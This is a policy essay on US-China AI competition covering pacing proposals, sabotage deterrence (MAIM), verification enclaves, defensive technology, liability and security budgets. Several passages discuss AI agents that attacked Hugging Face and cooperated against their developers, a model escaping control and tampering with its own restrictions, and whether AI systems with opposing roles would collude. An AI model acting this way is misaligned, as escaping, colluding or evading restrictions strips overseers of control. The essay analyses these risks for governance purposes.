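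*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Using up the whole lead would therefore gain them six months to a year. That is at best the lower end of what he wants, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with China, the step he is least confident about.

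The US lead may allow a longer slowdown than this suggests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a slower American industry would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If every two months of American slowdown delayed Chinese developers by one month, then with a nine-month lead the slowdown could last 18 months. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and it depends on how much of China's progress comes from distillation, which is disputed.

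Other critics object to how Amodei describes China. Shultz complains that he implies, without evidence, that Chinese developers do not care about losing control of AI, and credits American companies with more caution than their record supports. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a "lead" would consist of. A country could have the best model while its rival had more drones and factories, and a higher benchmark score does not by itself win a war. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but wants anyone who invokes a Chinese lead to name the capability and explain how China would use it.

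The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which predates Amodei's September plan, raises a different objection to his thinking. It argues that if frontier AI is as dangerous as he believes, a coalition of democracies cannot govern it alone. The institute would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the UN. Such a body would be fairer to countries outside the coalition, but much slower to create than a deal between two governments.

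### How much time one company can buy

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The delay will last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted it, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

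Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that it will postpone dangerous AI by two to three days, and thinks the group's model gives a slightly low estimate. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay, and much of what they learn will still be useful in January.

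Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Anthropic could lose customers and its place at the front in six weeks while the field as a whole hardly slows. The year Amodei hopes to gain is more than 100 times as long as the delay Lifland expects.

Other measures look better in the same forecasts. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) on the AI Futures Project's model. The benefit is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies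 spend on making AI more capable. Auditors would check how each company used its chips, and the freed chips could go to serving customers or safety research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 37 days to superintelligence |
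| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year before AI rapidly accelerates its own development |

These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the ranges are wide. The ranking is more believable than the exact numbers, because postponing one training run leaves most of a company's research untouched, while limiting research compute restricts the experiments themselves.

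Anthropic's delay could still be a useful signal, since the company gave up something it wanted. But Anthropic is not the American government, and Chinese officials have no reason to think its competitors will follow. They may also notice that the company announced the delay in an essay warning against letting authoritarian states build AI first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the most coercive of the three versions. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state has good reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, and they expect the state to use sabotage. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD)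 of nuclear strategy.

A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project. It could then secretly corrupt the project's training data or make its chips fail more often, and later openly attack its power or cooling systems. Bombing a data centre would be one of the last options, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably be unnecessary. They also think AI projects are hard to protect. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and an insider could still sabotage it.

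Most of this is deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that it works without lengthy treaty negotiations. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that they had stopped. The strategy is dual-track because they also want to use the threat as leverage for agreements. A state could demand inspections of its rival's data centres in return for leaving them alone. The powers could also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Eventually they could develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision, and share the benefits.

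The other two parts of the strategy are less controversial. To prevent proliferation, governments would track advanced chips and protect the parameters of dangerous models from theft, keeping both away from terrorists. To stay competitive, the United States would build more drones and make AI chips at home, so that a blockade of Taiwan could not cut off its chip supply.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a 20% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter a state from racing alone, or about 66% with the larger prize. These thresholds are the same as those for detection, but they assume that the sabotage succeeds and that the conflict doesn't continue afterward.

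Michael Mazarr, a RAND analyst, doubts both. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Progress towards superintelligence will probably come in many small steps, so no obvious moment would justify an attack, and spies may not know how far the other side has got. Each government would be close to paranoid about the other and might start a war over a misunderstanding. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because MAD kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first.

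The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how threatening to sabotage a rival's AGI project could backfire. If the first country to build AGI gains a permanent advantage and its rival can't punish it afterwards, each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system first. The threat of sabotage could make this worse by rewarding the side that hides its project and finishes quickly.

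Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since written a response to critics, and the original paper already addresses some of these objections. A few well-placed cyberattacks could ruin a training run, so its strategy does not require hundreds of bombs. The paper recommends that each side make its likely responses known in advance, so that limited sabotage does not look like the start of a war. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. The paper suggests that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, which would protect the site's secrets.

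The answer about cyberattacks is fairly persuasive for a single training run but weaker for a project that lasts years, because each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can then repair. A clear list of responses also doesn't supply the missing threshold, since a government could know exactly what would happen if it went too far without knowing what counts as too far. The capability to watch is probably the automation of AI research. American companies have already automated part of this work, and no state has publicly threatened to sabotage them over it.

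Mazarr's argument assumes that AI progress will be slow and uneven, and the acceleration in 2026 has made that assumption less reliable. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their data centres harder to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep data centres exposed so that each side can stop the other. A government could not do both. Dispersing and hiding data centres would also make them harder to inspect.

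### Something to trade

All three versions assume that competition produces something the rival wants. NATO's missiles were almost ideal for this purpose because both sides could count them, they had no civilian use, and NATO could scrap them and still be protected by American submarines and bombers.

The United States has no obvious equivalent in AI. The usual candidate is access to advanced chips, but Beijing has turned many of them away, and Amodei wants to keep export controls in place during negotiations. The controls may buy time, but Washington can't bargain with them if it won't lift them whatever China does. Beijing would value an American slowdown more. Under Amodei's plan, however, American companies would slow down by up to the length of their lead without waiting for China, so the United States would give up part of what it could offer before negotiations began.

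Brundage and Werner largely avoid the question, because they look for agreements that both sides would want without added incentives. That could work for pathogens, and perhaps for accidents, but it would not persuade a government to accept a cap on training that left it permanently behind. Hendrycks and colleagues do describe a trade, in which a state accepts inspections and its rival does not attack its data centres. This trade has value only if the threat of attack is credible.

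Governments can also become too attached to a bargaining chip to trade it away. In the early 1970s Henry Kissinger supported a new American cruise missile partly to trade it away in arms talks, but the armed forces came to value it and did not want to give it up. The risk is greater with frontier AI, because a model is useful as soon as it is finished. If a government encouraged its companies to build a stronger model for leverage, trading it away would mean telling those companies, their customers and its own generals to do without it.

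### Whether restraint would be returned

A rival also has to believe that its restraint will bring restraint in return. Reagan's offer made this exchange clear by promising that the United States would have no missiles of this type if the Soviet Union had none. The resulting treaty eliminated them on both sides.

Amodei's plan has no such end point, since the United States would stay ahead before, during and after the talks. In an essay on how AI competition might look in 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Chinese officials who read this could reasonably conclude that their restraint would make the gap permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became lasting.

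Brundage and Werner take this problem more seriously than the others do. Besides reassurance, they suggest that Washington pay for security work that helps everyone, such as fixing flaws in widely used open-source software. This would cost little and give China a small benefit whether or not talks succeeded. It would also be more convincing than speeches about winning, though it would not prove that the United States intended to slow down.

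The rival may also refuse to bargain because it expects to get what it wants without conceding anything. Soviet leaders had some reason to hope that European protesters would stop NATO's missile deployment, and they could wait until November 1983 to find out. NATO governments kept to their decision through four years of protest and several elections, which helped make their offer credible. Beijing, by contrast, has watched Washington restrict chip exports, allow them for a fee and then restrict them again, so a Chinese negotiator might sensibly wait for the next change.

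Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to share their worries about losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of its development. It did not expect a treaty. The texts the governments published afterwards do not mention speed. If officials discussed it in private, each side may know more about the other's intentions than the public does. But neither government has given other countries or its own companies any sign that restraint would be mutual.

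### Whether talks could finish in time

NATO's dual-track policy took eight years to produce a treaty. That delay was tolerable because neither side was going to win the Cold War with its missiles in the meantime.

AI negotiators may have much less time. In November, six forecasters connected with the AI Futures Project predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They relied on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. As recently as August, the forecaster with the earliest dates had given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. Forecasts that moved this far in three months could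 move back, but a government would be reckless to plan on having eight years.

Automated research would not necessarily decide the race. Fearon's argument that even a state with AGI could not safely attack a nuclear power would still apply, and both countries might automate research within months of each other. The deadline for an agreement also depends on the danger it addresses. A ban on AI-designed pathogens would be useful at any time before someone makes one, but a limit meant to prevent loss of control has to take effect before anyone builds the systems that might escape.

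Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would therefore reverse the usual dual-track order. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show Beijing that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would give Beijing clear evidence of restraint, but the American lead would shrink during the talks, and Chinese officials might be tempted to prolong them while their companies caught up.

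Larsen and Dean's limit on research compute is a less drastic way to gain time. They expect it to provide about a year, which they want governments to use to negotiate something more durable. An ordinary treaty would probably take longer. But American, Soviet and British negotiators wrote the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after five years of talks in which they learned what each side could detect and what it would never accept. If Washington and Beijing want to move that fast, their experts need to start testing sensors and agreeing on definitions well before their leaders are ready to sign.

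## The structural approach of changing incentives and defences

Even after a successful dual-track negotiation, each government has to keep monitoring whether the other honours its promises. People who favour a structural approach look for ways to make dangerous behaviour less profitable, or less harmful when it happens.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

People often sort AI risks into misuse and accidents, which include loss of control. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, in which the harm comes from the situation people are in and can occur even when every machine works properly and everyone involved means well. Their example is the European railway network of 1914, whose interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into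 a world war.

By one test, a risk is structural if better behaviour by one person would not have made much difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

AI could strengthen states' incentives to attack one another. OpenAI has published an example in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. In the decade after that, navies would make as much progress as they would have made in a century at the old pace, and by 2040 they might be able to find the submarines that the United States relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that feared losing its submarines might strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system had malfunctioned.

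The situation can also cause what looks like an accident. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and their new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

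A structural risk doesn't always need a structural remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of states coping with structural risks are treaties, including the Montreal Protocol. Conversely, a government can use a structural remedy against misuse, for instance by making it harder for anyone to buy the DNA of a dangerous virus.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

One structural remedy is to build chips and data centres that can prove an agreed fact, such as compliance with a cap on training, while keeping everything else secret. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) describes this approach, structured transparency, as enforcing rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside, whereas a driving licence also shows a customer's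 address to a barman who only needs to know their age.

Trask and colleagues explain why this is difficult. It is often hard to share one fact without sharing others, as with the licence, and anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Hiring a trusted overseer solves both problems, but someone then has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues divide a solution into five parts, and the table shows how each applies to a cap on training.

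| Part | What it provides | In a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody sees the data during processing | A program reads the operator's records, but the inspector does not |
| Output privacy | The answer does not give away the data | The inspector learns only that the training was below the cap |
| Input verification | The data come from the right source | The chips sign their own records |
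| Output verification | The processing was correct | Both governments can confirm which program ran |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules alone | A new program needs both governments' approval |

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that is the closest anyone has come to this with a valuable AI model. The evaluators wanted to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks, but Google did not want to hand over the model. Both sides therefore sent their material to a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses that number to sign a short code identifying the software it is running. Each side could check that code before sending anything.

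The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five test questions. The new pilot is an advance because both sides had secrets worth protecting. But it still required a lot of trust in Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped to verify the enclave. The evaluators also had to accept some Google code they could not inspect.

An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. Most companies can reasonably assume they won't, but Chinese officials would not assume this of Google and Nvidia, which are both American. The pilot also used a single H100, while a frontier model needs many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers enclaves better suited to checks on one chip than to full training runs, and notes that researchers have repeatedly broken an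 earlier Intel design.

### Reducing the damage

Another remedy is to build defences faster than weapons. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) traces this idea to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Secure software is the most obvious example. Drexler expects AI to write programs along with mathematical proofs that the programs behave as specified. A simple program can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. However, the proof covers only what the programmers thought to specify, and it won't stop an employee from giving away a password. A vast amount of older software without such proofs is also still in use.

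Defenders against biological weapons can instead control a material that attackers need. A chatbot may help someone design a virus, but that person still has to obtain the DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order check each order against the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and verify the customer's identity. In 2025, however, a team led by Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After a patch, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

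Good defences could also make restraint between states less frightening. In the earlier two-state example, making defeat worse raised the confidence a state needed in its rival from 71% to 93%. A state that could survive losing would need less confidence in its rival before it held back.

### Making haste expensive

Uber's engineers risked other people's lives because they were under pressure to look good. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that governments often change such pressures with regulation and legal liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

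Suppose a company would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model three months early, and rushing would add a 1% chance of an accident costing $50 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, so society would be better off if the company waited. The company will wait only if it expects to pay at least 40% of the damage. If it would go bankrupt after paying $15 billion, its expected cost is $150 million and it will release the model early, however strict the law is.

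Compulsory insurance can help with this problem, because the insurer charges the company in advance and can charge less if the company takes better precautions. The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry insurance since 1957, but it also caps their liability. Insurers would find frontier AI much harder to price, since they have no record of large accidents.

Under a licensing system, a regulator can stop a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, which makes licensing better suited to disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest practical obstacle to such measures within a country is that regulators lack money and expertise. No common authority exists to impose them across countries. A government might also worry that requiring caution only from its own companies would help its rival.

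### Sharing the benefits

States would have less reason to race if they expected to benefit from AI that someone else built. Suppose the winner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma had to give the loser 3 of its 10 units. At the lower estimate of the risk, a state that raced alone would get 4.5, less than the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. If its rival raced, it would get 0.5 by holding back and 0 by racing, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A transfer of just over 1.5 units would be enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game.

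A state with a decisive lead could break its promise to share the benefits. The promise would be more credible if the other state received something valuable in advance, such as a stake in a jointly owned data centre on neutral ground. The other state would also have to want the benefits, and Beijing's reluctance to import H200 chips shows that this is not guaranteed. Medicines or cheap energy would be safer to share than the parameters of a frontier model, which could spread the danger along with the benefits.

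### Drexler's late turn to cooperation

Drexler combines several of these remedies in one long-term strategy. His summary, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, starts from the idea that advanced AI will greatly expand "implementation capacity", the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems quickly. He argues this will give rivals less to fight over, better ways to check on each other and far stronger defences.

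The argument about resources comes from *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), which measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Suppose two equally rich states can split the proceeds of growth evenly, or one can try to seize 90% of everything. The table gives the results for two rates of growth, with each state's present wealth equal to 1.

| | 50% growth | Thousandfold growth |
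|---|---|---|
| Wealth after an even split | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Wealth of a state that seizes 90% | 2.7 | 1,800 |
| Wealth of the other state | 0.3 | 200 |
| How much larger the gain in value is from seizing 90% | 145% | 9% |
| Highest risk of failure worth taking | 59% | 8% |

The last row assumes that a failed attempt leaves the state as rich as it is today. With ordinary growth, the attempt would be worth making even if it would probably fail. With thousandfold growth, even a 10% risk of failure is too high. If failure could mean nuclear war, the state should accept far less risk.

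This argument is strong if leaders face one enormous jump in wealth, but Drexler acknowledges that it does not hold for a series of small steps. Thousandfold growth equals about 17 successive increases of 50%, and governments that fought over each increase would be in the table's first column every time. Leaders also want things that growth cannot multiply, such as Taiwan. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler admits that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

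A rich state can also still fear attack. *Coercive Cooperation* gives both states a payoff of 95 if they cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets −100, and if both seek to dominate, either could win or lose. Drexler thinks informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But by his figures, a state sure of success would do slightly better by dominating a cooperative rival, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If an attempt at domination had more than a 2.5% chance of ending in defeat, cooperation would have the higher expected payoff.

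Drexler relies on structured transparency and defence to create that chance of failure. Governments would check each other's forces without exposing them, using tools such as automatic redaction, limits on the number of questions, and permissions that need several parties' consent. They would then build defensive systems in huge numbers. He draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell the two apart. Drexler expects defence to win by numbers, because verification would keep offensive weapons scarce while factories turn out defensive ones. He does not assume that defensive weapons are naturally stronger.

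Drexler doesn't expect governments to do this soon, but *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) describes how they might come to it late. Analysts first prepare plans for defence and verification, partly through unofficial talks with their counterparts in rival countries. Governments keep competing until the uncertainty becomes too frightening, and then adopt those plans. They redirect their growing industrial capacity towards defence and check each other's progress. Eventually the new defences make the remaining disputes much less dangerous. He thinks the change could take years, or possibly months.

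This shift has some political advantages. Governments could prepare for it without giving up their present strategy, and arms companies would get new orders. To persuade a rival to join, a state could rely mainly on warnings about where the race was heading. Unlike a dual-track negotiator, it would not be demanding a concession, because Drexler thinks the rival would gain too.

### What AI would still have to achieve

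Most of this strategy depends on things nobody has yet done. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the order in which Drexler expects the necessary capabilities to arrive. Provably secure software would come first and make structured transparency possible, followed by much greater manufacturing capacity and then the rapid deployment of new kinds of system. Verifiably defensive systems in overwhelming numbers would come last because they depend on all the other capabilities.

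Secure software and structured transparency exist on a small scale, but nobody has shown that AI can expand physical production a thousandfold, or that inspectors can distinguish a defensive drone from an offensive one when software determines much of what it does. A state would also be able to mass-produce new weapons before its rivals had defences against them, so the most dangerous period might come just before the late turn.

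Drexler also assumes that people can steer very capable AI. He would organise it like a large institution, in which some systems propose plans, others criticise or carry them out, and humans choose between the plans. He argues that systems with opposing roles would be unlikely to conspire. In Amodei's account of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, some agents sacrificed themselves for the group. They did not have the opposing roles that Drexler recommends, so the attack doesn't refute him, but it is a reason for caution because it shows that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developers do not want.

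### A pathogen, a breakout and an escape

The structural approach is most promising against a small group that wants to make a pathogen. If every DNA supplier screened its orders, the group would need its own equipment and much more skill. Governments could make suppliers liable for careless sales and limit an outbreak with early detection and stocks of protective masks. None of this requires the United States and China to trust each other about superintelligence. But if only the companies with 90% of the market screen their orders, the group can buy from the others.

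A state preparing for breakout is a much harder case. It can order its own DNA companies to cooperate, and its courts are unlikely to punish a secret government project. Chips that reveal forbidden training would help, as would benefits that other states could withdraw. Defences would also help if they reduced what the state could gain. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for racing alone would only have to fall from 10 to below 8.5 to make racing less attractive than mutual restraint. Real governments might reduce a rival's gain by protecting their armed forces and power grids well enough that the rival's better AI could not disable them.

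The third case is a model that escapes its developer's control. Liability and licensing could make developers more careful before an escape, but afterwards there may be nobody able to pay for the damage. Sharing benefits would persuade states but not the model. Secure software would leave the model fewer computers to break into. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also stop a model that tampered with its own restrictions, because the software would no longer match the approved version. Their enclave measured software as it loaded, so catching later changes would require repeated checks. A model that could find flaws its defenders had missed might also find one in the enclave.

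### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Defences will be of limited use if AI helps attackers more than defenders. The best evidence on this so far comes from cybersecurity, and it is mixed.

The security company VulnCheck found evidence that, by mid-2026, attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 published software flaws that researchers had found with AI. The rate for all flaws was 1.4%, down from 1.9% a year earlier, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026). VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*).

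Attacks can still increase when attackers exploit a smaller percentage of flaws, if the total number of flaws grows enough. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January and 10,740 in August. By Google's count, which is narrower than VulnCheck's, attackers exploited 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws found with AI let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer.

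Google attributes the rise mainly to attackers exploiting dangerous known flaws faster, rather than to an increase in previously unknown ones. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and Google thinks they may be using AI to do this. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw being published and being known to be exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Defenders seem to be fairly good at finding flaws first, but less good at installing fixes in time.

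Finding software flaws has become much easier than dealing with them. Poireault reported that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for such flaws, had produced more than 23,000 findings. Of these, 126 had become entries in the public catalogue and one had led to a known attack. Someone has to check the rest, though some may be duplicates or false alarms.

Attackers are improving as well. *Google Detects First Potentially AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* (Apostol) reports that Google, for the first time, caught a criminal group with an AI-developed method of exploiting an unknown flaw, and disrupted the mass attack the group was planning. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February to break into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. Better passwords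 might have stopped that attack without any AI on the defenders' side. The office also found no widely accepted way to measure how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so any conclusion about which side it helps more is partly a judgement. AI probably helps defenders more when they have skilled staff and can install fixes quickly. Hospitals and small towns often have neither, and helping them would take money.

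### Shields that help attackers

Some defences also make attacks easier. A tool that finds software flaws for programmers to repair will find the same flaws for attackers. A country that vaccinated its whole population against a disease could use that disease as a weapon at less risk to itself. The superpowers worried that a country with good missile defences might likewise strike first and then stop the weakened response.

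Drexler's late turn from offensive to defensive weapons has this weakness too. He sees it as an advantage that factories and researchers could make the switch without starting again, but they could also switch back, so governments would have to keep checking what the factories made. Governments could begin with defences that have little use in an attack, such as DNA screening, air filters and repairs to widely used software.

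Most of the remedies also need some coordination. Lax DNA suppliers in one country can undermine screening everywhere, and a company may relocate to escape strict liability. Chips that prove compliance are useful only if both sides trust them, and sharing benefits between states requires an agreement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that new international institutions, much like treaties, need a common definition of the problem and credible punishments.

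Still, governments could do some of this work alone. A country that repairs the software in its power stations is safer whether or not its rivals do the same. A large country can also require screening of all the DNA sold within its borders, and foreign suppliers that want to keep their customers there would then have to screen those orders too.

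## Moving security budgets towards AI risks

Governments spend far more on defence than on protecting hospitals, screening DNA or testing frontier models. Some people who worry about AI therefore want governments to treat it as a matter of national security. This "reframing" can mean relabelling an existing programme, moving money from one defence use to another, or raising new money and justifying it as security spending.

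Relabelling existing security spending as AI risk spending does not by itself pay for any new work. Moving money within the defence budget takes it from somebody in the ministry, who will usually object. New money has to come from taxpayers, lenders or another department.

### New names and new money

In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

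The new name did not bring the British institute more money at first. DSIT, the government department responsible for it, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, twice its planned annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

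The same package includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for countermeasures against pathogens, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Another £70 million will go to a centre for software vulnerabilities and £60 million to a "National Cyber Shield". EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million for four security programmes, about two-thirds of the package. Ministers appealed to more than fear, as HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also advertised help for British AI firms and benefits for "every postcode".

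The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The request would therefore move money to AI testing from other civilian science, not from defence.

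### How large the budgets are

The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026) reports that world military spending reached a record in 2025 after 11 years of growth. MeriTalk reported that Trump's defence request for 2027 was 44% higher than the year before, although $350 billion of it depended on a separate budget bill.

Spending on military AI is hard to isolate because software is part of so many weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for drones and other autonomous systems, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 request would give it $54.6 billion, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. ExecutiveGov reported that the total request for drones and defences against them was three times the 2026 level. Many drones use little AI, so this total is only a rough guide to military AI spending.

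| What the money is for | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World military spending, 2025 | $2,887 billion | SIPRI |
| American military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | SIPRI |
| Chinese military spending, 2025 (estimate) | $336 billion | SIPRI |
| American defence request, 2027 | $1,500 billion | MeriTalk |
| American request for drones and counter-drone technology, 2027 | Over $74 billion | ExecutiveGov |
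| Reported private investment in American AI | $110 billion | Chatham House |
| UK AI Security Institute, planned for 2026/27 before the October increase | £60 million (about $80 million) | DSIT |
| CAISI, 2026 | $11 million | Gates and Szakal |

Congress may provide much less than Trump requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists a total of nearly $1.1 trillion. That includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, of which $3 billion would go to the autonomous warfare group. The bill covers only annual spending, so Congress could still add more separately.

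### What 1% would buy

One per cent of the Senate committee's defence bill is nearly $11 billion, about a thousand times CAISI's 2026 budget. Existing proposals would use only a small part of that $11 billion. A House draft would allow CAISI $100 million a year until 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*. The White House wants to cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian agency for cyber defence, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). Britain's four security programmes cost about $555 million.

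Congress could raise CAISI's budget to $100 million, cancel the cut to cyber defence and copy all four British programmes for about $1.35 billion in total. Even if it paid for everything in a single year, the cost would be about an eighth of 1% of the defence bill.

It is less clear how to spend the other $9 billion or so. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and fewer still are working on sensors to verify a treaty. A sudden increase in funding might mostly raise these people's salaries. A government could spend more on things companies already know how to supply, such as replacements for old hospital computers, but the scarcest kinds of AI safety work would have to grow over several years.

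CAISI has support in both the White House and Congress. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported. In June a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a permanent basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But bills of this kind only authorise spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money.

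### NATO's 1.5%

European governments may find it easier to pay for protection against AI risks because they have already promised to spend more on similar protections. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core military needs, and NATO's declaration lets members count up to 1.5% for protecting critical infrastructure, defending networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, innovation and the arms industry.

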